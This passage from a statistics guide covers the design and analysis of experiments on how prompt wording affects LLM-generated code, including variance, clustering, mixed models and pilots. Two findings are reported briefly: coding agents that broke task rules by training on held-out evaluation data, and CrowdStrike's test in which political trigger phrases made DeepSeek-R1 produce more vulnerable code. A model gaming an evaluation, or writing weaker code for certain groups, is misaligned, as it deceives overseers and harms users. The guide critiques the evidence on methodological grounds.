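Zhou and colleagues derive the same rule for a single score, with the variance between tasks in place of ω². In their data, repeated runs became worthwhile once a problem required more resources than about 3.5 generations, and five runs per problem were the best choice only if a problem required as much as about 88 generations. For the difference in the example experiment, σ/ω is 3.3, so ten generations per task are already the best choice when a task requires nine times the resources of a generation.

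Suppose a task costs $5 to write and check and a generation costs 5 cents. The example experiment then costs $240, and the rule gives about 33 generations. The table compares this budget with a budget of 800 programs in which tasks are free.

| Generations per task and condition | Tasks, if 800 programs are the limit | Minimum detectable effect | Tasks, if $240 is the limit | Minimum detectable effect |
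|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.20 | 47 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.21 | 46 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.22 | 43 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.24 | 40 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.27 | 34 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.33 | 26 | 0.21 |

The exact number of generations matters little near the best value. With $240, any number from 20 to 50 gives almost the same result. Where the table shows a tie, more tasks are the better choice because they cover more of the kind of work the researcher wants to describe.

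An experiment on question answering tested such a trade-off directly. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, compared two ways for a model to search for documents before it answers. They spent about 34 million tokens on each of three designs:

- 446 questions, with two searches per question and one answer per search, gave a standard error of 1.03 points.
- 298 questions, with three searches and one answer, gave 1.18 points.
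- 174 questions, with two searches and five answers, gave 1.54 points.

Adding questions was the best use of tokens. The first design was also more cost-effective than the second at search prices of up to $1 per 1,000 requests. Above that price this advantage was uncertain, and Ning and colleagues could not establish whether the first design beat the third at any search price. The search price mattered because each new question needed new searches, while extra answers reused documents the model had already found. The questions came from existing collections, so there was no cost for writing them.

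Repeating generations improves precision, and it also lets the researcher separate generation noise from task variation, which she can't do with one program per task and condition. She can then tell which of the two to reduce. Repetition can also expose faulty tasks. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) measure each prompt's difficulty by the share of its answers that are correct, and use this measure to look for errors in a benchmark.

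Some metrics need more repetition than others. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) studied comparisons between model responses and human ratings. They found that, for many common metrics, even five to ten responses per item from each source were too few for reliable tests.

The researcher could also use some of her generations to test more wordings of each condition. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) examined surveys with language models as simulated respondents. For a fixed number of queries, adding prompt variants gave more power than adding repeats or simulated people. More wordings help when the claim is about a condition in general. If one wording of "throwaway" produces 0.1 more warnings than another, adding tasks or generations won't average out that difference.

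### 584 runs of one task

The largest study of repeated runs on a single programming task shows how many runs a team needs when it cares only about its own task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. Each agent could edit the program and try up to 40 versions. The researchers scored the finished programs by AUC, the chance that a program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, on a million flights the agents never saw. The starting program scored 0.7148.

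"Agent" here means the software around the model, so each combination of agent and model is a separate system. The 584 runs came in three parts. First, six agents ran with six model services, about three times per combination. Then three of those agents ran 52 times with each of two models, for 312 runs. Finally, the same three agents ran 52 times each with a larger model.

Nearly every run improved the program, but repeated runs of the same system typically differed more than the systems' averages did. In the 312 runs, the six systems' average scores spanned 0.0095, while the median standard deviation between runs of one system was 0.0107. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then compared every possible set of three runs from one system with every possible set of three from another that used the same model. Depending on the pair of systems, the one with the lower overall average came out ahead in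 28% to 44% of these comparisons; chance alone would give 50%.

With a single fixed task, ω² drops out of Miller's formula, as it does in Bjarnason and colleagues' calculation for a fixed benchmark. The number of runs for each system is then 2 × 2.80² × sd² / gap², or about

**16 × sd² / gap²**

where sd is the standard deviation between runs and gap is the true difference between the systems.

| Comparison | Observed gap in AUC | Runs needed per system |
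|---|---|---|
| Larger model against smaller model | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Best against worst agent, larger model | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Best against worst agent, smaller model | 0.0039 | 113 |

These are the widest gaps among three agents, chosen after the results were in. Telling the two closest agents apart would take more runs. With around 150 valid runs of each model, the gain from the larger model was clear, at 7.1 standard errors from zero. But a team that ran each model only once would have had a 28% chance of seeing the smaller one do better.

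A few extreme runs can add a lot of noise. Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on labelled data reserved for evaluation. Removing them hardly changed the differences between systems but lowered the median standard deviation from 0.0133 to 0.0107. By the formula, that reduces the number of runs needed by about a third.

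When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka discarded rule-breaking runs and kept the best of three attempts, the median score was 0.0081 higher than with one attempt. A few runs can therefore be enough for a team that wants one good program, but finding out which agent is better takes more.

The number of runs needed also depends on the data used for scoring. The agents had tuned their programs on flights from 2006, the year of the hidden test. On flights from 2007, the larger model's advantage fell from 0.0091 to 0.0027, and detecting it would take about 82 runs of each model instead of 21. The study covers one task and measures how well a program predicts, not how clean its code is, so its standard deviations can't be applied to warnings or complexity. But it does not support the common practice of ranking agents on three runs.

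### Why significant results from small experiments exaggerate

When an experiment with low power detects a real effect, the estimate is almost always too large. Suppose the true difference is 0.1 warnings per 100 lines and the researcher uses 40 tasks with one generation per condition. The standard error is 0.23, so only estimates beyond 0.45 in either direction are significant. Every significant estimate is therefore at least four times the true difference in magnitude.

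Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, separate two errors that a significant result can contain. A type S error is an estimate with the wrong sign. A type M error is an exaggerated magnitude, and *Beyond Power Calculations* measures it by the factor by which a significant estimate can be expected to overstate the effect. Both follow from the true effect and the standard error:

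| Design (true difference 0.1) | Power | Average size of a significant estimate | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, 1 generation | 7% | 0.54 | 11% |
| 40 tasks, 10 generations | 22% | 0.22 | Under 1% |
| 228 tasks, 10 generations | 80% | 0.11 | Almost none |

In the smallest design, about one significant result in nine would suggest that the throwaway description improves the code when it makes it worse. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) recounts a more extreme example from Gelman and Carlin, in which a study with 6% power would exaggerate the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of its significant results would have the wrong sign.

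The significance threshold causes only part of this exaggeration. The type M error averages the absolute sizes of the estimates, and noise alone makes that average larger than the true effect. *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* gives an example with 10% power in which the exaggeration factor is about 3.5 among significant results but 1.4 among all results. In the smallest design above, the average absolute size of all estimates would be 0.20, so noise alone doubles the effect and the threshold adds the rest of the exaggeration.

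*Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* describes it as a fallacy to take a significant result from a small experiment as a sign of a strong effect, on the grounds that a weak one would have been so hard to detect. Noise as well as a real effect can push an estimate past the significance threshold, and in a small experiment an estimate that passes does so mostly because of noise.

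The exaggeration can also make the next experiment too small. If the researcher finds a significant difference of 0.54 and plans a follow-up to detect that size, she will calculate from the formula that 57 tasks with one generation per condition are enough. If the true difference is 0.1, her follow-up has a power of about 8%. It will probably find no significant difference, and readers may conclude that the first result failed to replicate when both experiments were too small.

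*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that underpowered experiments were widespread in natural language processing and warned that statistically significant improvements in small comparisons were likely to exaggerate or reverse the true effect. Gelman and Carlin recommend calculating the expected exaggeration and the chance of a reversed sign after an experiment as well as before it. The calculation should use an effect size from outside the experiment, such as one from earlier research, because the experiment's own estimate may already be inflated.

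### Estimating the variances from a pilot

The researcher needs values for generation noise and for ω² before she can use the formula. A pilot with ten tasks and five generations per task and condition takes 100 programs, and the calculation has three steps:

1. For each task and condition, she computes the variance of the five programs' warning counts per 100 lines. The average over all 20 groups estimates the generation noise, here about 1.0.
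2. For each task, she subtracts one condition's average from the other's, and then computes the variance of the ten differences. With the example's numbers, this should be about 0.09 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.49.
3. She subtracts the part that comes from generation, 0.2 + 0.2, which leaves about 0.09 for ω².

Skipping the last step would make the estimate of ω² more than five times too large, and she might add more tasks when she needed more generations. A larger pilot does not remove this bias, because it depends on the number of generations, not the number of tasks. Wang used five answers per question on a mathematics test and found that the uncorrected estimate was still off by about 70% with 2,000 resampled questions.

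Even the corrected estimate of ω² is rough. The pilot measures generation noise to within about 16%, because it uses all 100 programs to do so. But the estimate of ω² depends on only ten differences. Its typical error is about 0.23, more than twice the true value of ω², and it can be negative, so it is sensible to calculate the sample size for several plausible values. To detect a difference of 0.2 with ten generations, the researcher needs 40 tasks if the effect is the same on every task, 57 if it varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 110 if the standard deviation is 0.6.

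Other experiments have had the same trouble. When Ning and colleagues increased the number of searches per question from two to five on the same 48 questions, the estimated share of variance from questions fell from 70% to 32%, while the share from searches rose from 17% to 55%. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs per problem, but found that estimates of the ratio of generation noise to task variation from such a pilot were off by about 0.2 on average, when the typical ratio was only 0.34.

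A simpler method avoids the split. If the main experiment will use the same number of generations as the pilot, the researcher can divide the variance of the differences from the second step by the new number of tasks. Ning and colleagues used a 96-question pilot in this way to forecast the standard errors of their three designs, and the forecasts were within 3.5% of the measured values. Splitting the variance did not improve the forecasts, which had errors of up to 4.0%, even though two of the designs used different numbers of repeats from the pilot.

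The pilot's estimate of the effect itself is less useful, because 100 programs are too few to measure it well. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) used a pilot estimate to plan a test of whether a measure of code quality predicts how many tokens three models use to review a proposed change. For every model, the estimate implied a sample larger than the 465 changes that the study managed to collect. The main hypothesis therefore required the effect to have the same direction in all three models, but not to be significant in each.

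### The smallest effect worth detecting

The effect size in the formula should be the smallest difference that would matter. *Bad Smells in Software Analytics Papers* (2018) recommends choosing it before the study, partly because published effects tend to be overestimates. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka suggest using the smallest difference that would change a decision.

A company can decide how small a difference its experiment needs to detect by estimating the developer time at stake. If a team generates 50,000 lines of code a month and a developer spends five minutes on each analyser warning, a difference of 0.1 warnings per 100 lines means 50 extra warnings, or about four hours of work. If the team would rewrite its prompts to save four hours a month, it needs an experiment that can detect a difference of 0.1. Otherwise, a smaller experiment is enough.

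It is harder to choose the smallest effect worth detecting when the question is scientific. A researcher who wants to know whether a model follows cues about the purpose of code might care about any real difference, but no experiment can detect every difference. She could set a threshold by comparing the effect with a familiar one. For example, if the newest model produces 0.5 fewer warnings per 100 lines than the one before it, she might decide that an effect of the prompt matters once it reaches a fifth of that, or 0.1 warnings per 100 lines.

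The choice matters more as generations become cheaper. In Wang's example, one model has a 60% probability of answering each question correctly and another has 61%. With enough answers per question, this difference is certain to become statistically significant even if it matters little in practice, so researchers need a separate standard for effect size.

If the largest experiment a researcher can run is too small to reliably detect the smallest effect she has chosen, she can look for a less noisy metric, collect more tasks, narrow her claim to the tasks she has, or decide not to run the experiment. Lowering the power or raising the "smallest effect" until the formula gives a sample size she can manage only hides the problem.

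### What cheaper designs give up

Developers who change their prompts every day can't run hundreds of tasks for each edit. In *DeltaSelect*, Conn (2026) proposes a method for choosing a few tasks and running each once. The method starts from the published results of DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks that 50 combinations of model and reasoning level had attempted four times each. For every task, it checks how well a single run tracks the score on the whole benchmark, and it picks the most reliable tasks that fit within a budget. It also records the share of tests that a program passes, because a pass or fail result would discard partial progress.

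Conn drew one run per combination at random 10,000 times and calculated each task's correlation with the full score each time. Only 22 of the 113 tasks had a correlation of at least 0.50 in 95% of the draws.

Conn revised a coding agent's instructions using eight selected tasks and 13 evaluations, which cost $27.86 in total. The cost of running all eight tasks fell from $4.18 with the first version to $1.75 with the adopted one, and it fell on every task (p = 0.008). The score rose from 36.5% to 42.4%, but with a standard error of 5.9 points the gain was not significant (p = 0.326). A design with that standard error has 80% power only if the true gain is at least about 17 points, according to the formula for the minimum detectable effect.

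The method saves money at several costs:

- **Breadth.** Eight tasks can't represent a whole benchmark, and repeated revisions may fit the instructions to those eight.
- **A variance of its own.** With one run per task, the experiment can't measure its generation noise. Conn borrowed the noise from published runs of the same model at a higher reasoning level in another scaffold, and the p-value for the score depends on that choice.
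- **Transfer.** Published results did not carry over to the scaffold in the case study. The eight tasks should have given a score of about −0.5% on the method's scale, which can go below zero, but the first run scored 20.4%.
- **Evidence for the selection.** Conn did not compare the chosen tasks with randomly chosen tasks of the same total cost, so the benefit of the selection is unknown.

Conn also estimated that nine tasks, costing $113, would be enough to separate two models that differ by 20 points on the full benchmark. The published runs on the full benchmark cost $3,064. Conn counts nine tasks as enough because a result of the expected size would have a p-value of 0.047. But about half of results would fall below the expected size, so the design has only about 50% power.

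DeltaSelect may also suit prompt experiments poorly, because it favours tasks on which stronger models do better, and these may not be the tasks on which a description such as "throwaway script" changes the code. If the description mainly affects error handling, selecting tasks by overall ability could leave out most of those that would show the effect.

Conn argues that requiring significance for every edit would make development impractical, and that a change that fixes a known fault can be worth keeping if nothing gets visibly worse. This argument is reasonable for a developer who can reverse the change later. It is weaker support for a published claim that a prompt affects code quality, because readers can't see the faults the developer saw, and an eight-task experiment would miss most of the differences they might care about.

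## Why are 800 programs not 800 independent observations?

Most simple formulas for a standard error assume that observations are independent, meaning that how far one is from the average doesn't help predict the next. Programs for the same task break this assumption. If nine programs for a file-parsing task each have about 8 warnings per 100 lines, the tenth will probably have about 8 too, even if the average across all tasks is 5.

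*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) explains the consequences with an invented trial of two cat foods. On each of 28 days, one of seven cats eats one recipe in the morning and the other in the evening. A test that treats the 56 meals as independent gives a p-value of 0.09. Seven cats are weaker evidence about cats in general than 56 would be. But each cat eats both recipes several times, so an analysis can remove its general appetite from the comparison, which strengthens the evidence. The p-value of 0.09 could therefore be too low or too high.

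Pseudoreplication means treating repeated measurements as separate subjects. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) compares a model that answers 40 prompts in one session to a person who reads 40 sentences. Each produces 40 observations from one source.

### What ten programs per task are worth

The intraclass correlation measures how alike the members of a group are. It is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. For one condition of the example experiment, the groups are tasks, and the correlation is 4.0 / (4.0 + 1.0) = 0.8.

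The design effect turns this correlation into a penalty. If each group has m members, then

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation**

The design effect is the factor by which grouping programs by task inflates the variance of an average, relative to independent observations. With ten programs per task, it is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2. The 400 programs written under one condition therefore estimate that condition's average only as precisely as 400 / 8.2, or about 49, programs from different tasks. The naive standard error of the average, which assumes independence, is √(5.0 / 400), or 0.11, while the correct one is 0.32.

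| Generations per task (40 tasks) | Programs in one condition | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.0 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 1.8 | 44 |
| 10 | 400 | 8.2 | 49 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 80.2 | 50 |

The last column cannot exceed 50. If all programs for a task had the same number of warnings, the correlation would be 1 and the column would stay at 40, the number of tasks. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the same limit for patients who share a medical practice.

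Grouping is usually much weaker in studies of people. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical correlation of 0.01 to 0.10 for trials that assign whole hospital sites or teaching programmes to a method of instruction. Even a correlation of 0.05 nearly doubles the required sample when each group has 20 learners. Programming tasks can differ from one another far more than classes of students do.

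The penalty of 8.2 applies to one condition's average and is much too large for the difference between conditions. If the researcher pairs each throwaway program with a production program for the same task and subtracts, each difference has a variance of 0.09 + 2.0 = 2.09. The ten differences from a task share only the 0.09, so the intraclass correlation is 0.04 and the design effect is 1.4. The 400 differences therefore carry about as much information as 288 independent ones.

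### Two opposite mistakes

A researcher who ignores the tasks can go wrong in either direction, depending on her method. She might pair the programs arbitrarily within each task, the first throwaway program with the first production program and so on, and then test all 400 differences as if they were independent. Or she might pool the 400 throwaway programs, pool the 400 production programs, and compare the two pools with an ordinary two-sample test.

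The table applies both methods, and the correct analysis for comparison, to the observed difference of 0.15 warnings per 100 lines. The false-positive rate is the probability of concluding that there is an average effect on tasks of this kind when the true average effect is zero.

| Analysis | Standard error it gives | p-value for a difference of 0.15 | False positives with 10 generations | False positives with 100 generations |
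|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average within each task first | 0.085 | 0.078 | 5% | 5% |
| Treat 400 pairs as independent | 0.072 | 0.038 | 10% | 39% |
| Compare two pools of 400 programs | 0.158 | 0.34 | Under 0.1% | 6% |

The arbitrary pairs give too many false positives because their standard error leaves out part of the variation of the effect between tasks. The problem grows with the number of generations because each extra program shrinks the naive standard error, while the true one cannot fall below 0.047 with 40 tasks. A researcher who uses 100 generations per task and treats every pair as an independent observation will get a false positive in 39% of experiments where there is no effect.

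With ten generations per task, the test comparing the two pools is too conservative because it counts the large differences between tasks as noise, although every task appears equally often in both pools. It almost never gives a false positive, but its power to detect a true difference of 0.2 is only about 10%, compared with 65% for the correct analysis. Beyond about 89 generations per task, the test becomes too lenient.

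The arbitrary pairs do little harm to a claim about these 40 tasks alone, because their standard error of 0.072 is close to the 0.071 that generation noise alone produces. Using that standard error for a conclusion about tasks in general is a mistake.

### Analyses that keep each task together

The simplest correct method reduces each task to one number. For each task, the researcher averages the ten programs under each condition and subtracts one average from the other, which gives her 40 differences. If their standard deviation is 0.54, the standard error is 0.54 / √40, or 0.085. Because she has estimated the standard deviation from only 40 values, she should use the t-distribution, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.02 standard errors and the p-value from 0.078 to 0.086.

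This method reduces 800 programs to 40 numbers, but it doesn't waste the data, because using ten programs for each average makes that average more precise. Lin notes that when every task has the same number of programs, averaging is mathematically equivalent to the more elaborate models described below, and that researchers should not dismiss it for being simple.

The clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences that Miller applies to tests of language models, starts from the individual values and adds a correction for those that belong together. For n differences d with the average d̄,

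**SE² = naive SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄)**

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different values from the same group. If values in a group tend to lie on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products cancel.

The correction is easy to follow for the 400 arbitrary pairs:

- The naive variance is 2.09 / 400 = 0.0052.
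- Each task contributes 10 × 9 = 90 products, so 40 tasks contribute 3,600. Each product averages 0.09, because two differences from one task have nothing in common except how that task responds to the description.
- The correction is 3,600 × 0.09 / 400² = 0.0020. The total is 0.0072, and its square root is 0.085, as before.

Miller measured the size of the correction on results from Anthropic's models, using tests in which related questions are grouped. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. On MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which corresponds to a design effect of 3.5 and an intraclass correlation of about 0.28. On RACE-H, another reading test, which has only three or four questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10.

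A third method, the cluster bootstrap, needs no formula for the standard error, so it is most useful for quantities that lack a convenient one, such as a ratio of medians. A computer draws 40 tasks at random from the original 40, with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It takes all the programs of each drawn task, calculates the difference between conditions, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. Mahmud and colleagues used this method on their 24 back-end tasks. Drawing individual programs instead of whole tasks would again treat the programs as independent.

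A permutation test measures how often randomly relabelling the data would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Shuffling the labels "throwaway" and "production" among the 20 programs of each task tests whether the description affects any program for these 40 tasks. In the example, this would give a p-value of about 0.04. Another method treats the task as the unit by randomly either swapping all 20 labels in each task or keeping them all, and would give about 0.09. This second test suits a claim about tasks of this kind, provided that the effects are roughly symmetric around their average.

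### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model describes every program with one equation and estimates all the sources of variation together:

**warnings = β₀ + Tₜ + (β₁ + Sₜ) × x + e**

Here x is 1 for a throwaway program and 0 for a production program. β₀ is the average level of warnings under the production description, and β₁ is the average effect of the throwaway description. Both are fixed effects, so they would be the same in any repeat of the experiment. Tₜ is how far task t is above or below the average level, Sₜ is how far the description's effect on that task is from the average effect, and e is generation noise. Tₜ and Sₜ are random effects, because another set of tasks would have different values. Fitting the model requires estimating only how widely these values spread, which in the example is 2.0 for Tₜ and 0.3 for Sₜ.

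Statisticians call Tₜ a random intercept and Sₜ a random slope. Many published models contain only the intercept, which lets tasks differ in their level of warnings but assumes the description has the same effect on all of them. In the example, intercept-only models have almost the same false-positive rates as the arbitrary pairs, about 10% with ten generations and 40% with 100. Readers therefore can't judge an analysis just from the statement that it "used a mixed-effects model". Lin's sample code has only random intercepts, with a note that slopes should usually be added if the condition varies within items, as it does in nearly every prompt experiment.

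Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated a related test, of whether an effect differs between two groups of units, with 24 units in total. In the example, this would mean testing whether the description matters more for file-handling tasks than for sorting tasks. Without the random slope, the false-positive rate was 17% with four repeats per condition, 27% with eight and 40% with 16. With the slope, it stayed at about 6%. The rate without the slope rose faster than in the example because the simulated effects varied more between units, relative to the noise.

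Researchers disagree about how many random slopes to include. Barr and colleagues recommend including every slope the design allows, and found in simulations that this reduces power only slightly, even when some of the slopes do not vary. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) accept that models with only random intercepts can produce more false positives, but argue that the fullest model can greatly reduce power. Sparse data can also make very full models impossible to fit.

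The dispute matters most for designs with several factors, such as two descriptions, four programming languages and three models. In the example, only one slope is in question, the slope for the effect being tested. Barr's simulations suggest keeping it, since a model with only the critical slope performed about as well as the full model.

Dropping the slope just because a preliminary test shows no significant variation between tasks would be risky. With 40 tasks and ten generations, such a test would miss the true variation of 0.3 in about half of all experiments, leaving the researcher with the faulty model.

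For a balanced experiment with one comparison, a mixed-effects model gives nearly the same answer as an analysis of task averages and is easier to get wrong. It is worth using when tasks have unequal numbers of programs or when the design has more than one kind of grouping.

### When there are few tasks

All these methods estimate the variation between tasks from the tasks themselves, so they become unreliable when there are few. The clustered formula that Miller gives makes no allowance for a small number of groups, and the usual threshold of 1.96 treats the standard error as exactly known. If the differences between conditions are normally distributed across tasks, the real false-positive rates for a test at the 0.05 level are as follows:

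| Tasks | False positives with the clustered formula and 1.96 | Correct threshold for task averages (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 7% | 2.09 |
| 40 | 6% | 2.02 |

A t-test on the task averages keeps the false positive rate at 5% in all four cases but reduces power. It also assumes a normal distribution, an assumption that is hard to check with five tasks and fails if one unusual task accounts for most of the effect.

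The other methods also have problems when there are few tasks. With five tasks, the cluster bootstrap understates the variance by about a fifth, and a permutation test that swaps whole tasks has only 2⁵ = 32 possible arrangements. Its smallest two-sided p-value is therefore 2/32, or about 0.06, so no result can be significant at the 0.05 level. A mixed-effects model may estimate the variation of the effect across tasks at exactly zero, which makes it equivalent to a model without a random slope. With ten tasks and the example's true values, this would happen in more than a quarter of experiments.

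Lin suggests about 20 groups as a rough minimum for multilevel models and ordinary clustered standard errors, but stresses that the limit depends on the data. With fewer groups, researchers can use corrected versions of the clustered standard error. With fewer than five, Lin advises them to treat the results as descriptive and not to generalise from them.

### Tasks that belong together

The 40 tasks may also fall into groups. Tasks from one software project share a style and libraries, and tasks made from one template may differ only in a number. If a throwaway description leads the model to skip error handling around one project's database, it will probably do so in every task from that project.

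Suppose the 40 tasks come from eight projects, with five tasks each, and that half of the 0.09 variance in the description's effect lies between projects. The intraclass correlation between task differences from the same project is then 0.045 / 0.29, or 0.16. This gives a design effect of 1.6, which raises the standard error from 0.085 to 0.108. With only eight projects, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.36 standard errors on either side of the estimate. It runs from about −0.11 to 0.41, compared with −0.02 to 0.32 when the researcher treated the tasks as unrelated.

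On real data, she can average the differences within each project and test the eight averages, or use the clustered formula with projects as the groups. Either method also accounts for the grouping of programs within tasks, because each task belongs to only one project. The right group is the largest one she wants to generalise beyond.

The Turbulence benchmark shows that an experiment can have far more programs than independent groups. In *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson wrote 60 templates for Python problems. One template asks for the sum of the even numbers between two positions in a list, and filling in different positions gives different questions. They made 100 questions from each template and put each question to a model five times, so each of the 22 models produced 30,000 programs at each of two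 temperatures.

Honarvar and colleagues reduced the 500 programs from each template to one score, so they compared models on 60 values instead of 30,000. The results support that choice because success depended heavily on the template. The strongest models had median scores above 95% but did much worse on 9 to 14 of the 60 templates.

The comparison then used a test for two separate samples, although all models had received the same questions. This is the cautious mistake from the table of two pools. It matters most in Honarvar and colleagues' comparisons of a model at temperature 0 with the same model at its default temperature, which mostly found no meaningful difference in accuracy. The two sets of scores probably rise and fall together across templates, so a paired test would have had a better chance of detecting a small difference.

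### One wording is a sample of one

The prompts for all 400 throwaway programs in the example experiment also used the same sentence to tell the model about the throwaway script. If the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about throwaway descriptions in general, the experiment has a sample of only one description.

Suppose that different wordings of the same condition shift the average number of warnings with a standard deviation of 0.1, by the same amount on every task. With W wordings per condition, the standard error of the difference becomes

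**√(0.29 / 40 + 2 × 0.1² / W)**

| Wordings per condition | Generations per wording and task | Standard error for the condition in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.165 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.131 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.106 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.096 |

Every row uses 800 programs. With one wording per condition, the standard error is about twice the 0.085 that the researcher would calculate, and even unlimited tasks and generations would only reduce it to 0.14. She can't detect this from her data, because with one wording per condition she can't estimate how much results vary between wordings. She must either use several wordings per condition or limit her claim to the two she tested.

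Psychologists of language have long faced this problem. An experimenter might show many people two kinds of words and find that they read one kind faster. The usual analysis allowed for differences between people, so the result applied to readers in general, but it treated the few chosen words as if they were the whole language. Herbert H. Clark criticised this practice in his 1973 article *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. As Barr and colleagues summarise his argument, words and sentences have peculiarities just as people do, and an analysis must account for both kinds of difference.

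Psychologists responded by running two tests, one on the averages for each person and one on the averages for each word, and accepting a result if both were significant. This is still too lenient. Suppose a difference is 2.2 standard errors from zero both when a researcher analyses it by task and when she analyses it by wording. Both tests are significant, but each leaves out a source of uncertainty that the other includes. Adding the two variances makes the standard error √2 times larger, so the difference is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. Clark proposed a statistic that adds the variances, but many psychologists considered it too cautious because it counts some noise twice. Mixed-effects models can include both sources of uncertainty, with one set of random effects for tasks and another for wordings.

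Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999), in *How to deal with `the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*, replied that experimenters can also control such variation through the design, by matching the materials or using the same ones in every condition. The example experiment already uses the same tasks in both conditions. The wording has to differ between conditions, but the researcher can match it. She could write several sentence frames, such as "This code is for a …" and "I need this for a …", and complete each with "throwaway script" or "production service". Any effect of the frame then cancels in the subtraction, just as the level of a task does. The difference still depends on the choice of the two phrases, which she can vary separately.

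### Testing against irrelevant rewordings

A large enough experiment will find a significant difference between almost any two prompts, even two that mean the same thing. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a small Llama model whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and repeated the question with the name written "R.A. Fisher". They collected about 169,000 answers to each version, and 87.0% were yes without the dots, compared with 94.8% with them. The difference is real, with a p-value of practically zero, but nobody would interpret it as a difference of opinion about Fisher.

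Their solution changes the null hypothesis. The usual one states that two prompts produce the same rate of "yes" answers. The new one states that the tested prompt's rate lies within the range produced by harmless rewordings of the original. The test has four steps:

1. The researcher lists rewordings that she considers equivalent. For the Fisher question there were 72, with changes such as "Professor" before the name or "worked as a" instead of "was a".
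2. She samples some of them and estimates each one's rate from repeated answers.
3. She estimates the rate for the tested prompt and finds the rewording with the closest rate.
4. She rejects the null hypothesis only if even this smallest gap exceeds a threshold, which depends on how widely the rewordings vary and how many answers she can afford.

In one run, the estimated rates for the rewordings ranged from about 90% to 100%, and the threshold was a gap of 8.5 percentage points. The test rarely rejected the version with dots. It readily detected a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist" and, with enough answers, a change to "geneticist".

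The method takes too much computation to apply directly to code. Its formal guarantee against false positives, at the 10% level, held only from about two million answers. The full set of more than 20 million one-word answers took 100 hours on one GPU and cost about $200, and whole programs are hundreds of times longer. The method also works only for yes-or-no results, and its calculations assume that the rates of the rewordings are spread evenly over their range, which they were not.

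The idea still works with only a few wordings. Suppose the researcher writes five wordings for each condition and calculates the average number of warnings for each wording over the same 40 tasks. If all five throwaway averages are higher than all five production averages, she can calculate how likely a separation this complete would be by chance. There are 252 ways to divide ten wordings into two groups of five, and two of them separate the groups completely, so the p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. With three wordings per condition, the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, so she needs at least four to get below 0.05. Placebo prompts, which add a remark unrelated to quality, extend this comparison to changes of meaning that should not matter.

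### An experiment with 121 trigger configurations

CrowdStrike's large test of DeepSeek-R1 combined tasks, trigger words and repeats. The company wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as cryptography and database access. It added the triggers to the system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", with phrases such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

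There were 121 versions of this instruction. That number fits a design in which 13 named organisations appear alone and 12 general contexts, such as a bank or a hospital, each appear with nine political additions, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by Uyghurs". One of the 12 contexts and one of the nine additions are blank. CrowdStrike tested each of the 50 tasks with every version five times, which makes 50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 requests per model. A second language model rated how vulnerable each program was on a scale from 1 to 5. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 programs that a person had also rated.

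The results for each version of the instruction therefore come from at most 250 programs, five for each of 50 tasks. With 250 programs, the 27.2% vulnerability rate for an industrial control system in Tibet would mean 68 vulnerable programs, and the 19% rate without a trigger would mean 47 or 48. CrowdStrike says that several triggers produced statistically significant deviations, but it names no test, gives no p-values and does not say whether the analysis accounted for the tasks.

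Treating all 250 programs in each group as independent gives a p-value of about 0.03 for this comparison. The correct value depends on the results for each task, which the report does not include. If half of the variance in whether a program is vulnerable lies between tasks, a paired analysis gives a p-value of about 0.006 when the trigger has a similar effect on all tasks (a standard deviation of 10 percentage points), and about 0.10 when the effect is concentrated in some tasks (a standard deviation of 30 points). The published percentages therefore do not determine how strong the evidence is about programming tasks in general.

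In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked the model several times for a complete website for a Uyghur community. Every version had severe security flaws, whereas websites for a football fan club had milder ones. The repetition shows that the model responds consistently to these two requests. But each request was a single task with a single wording, so the follow-up can't show which of the many differences between them made the flaws more severe.

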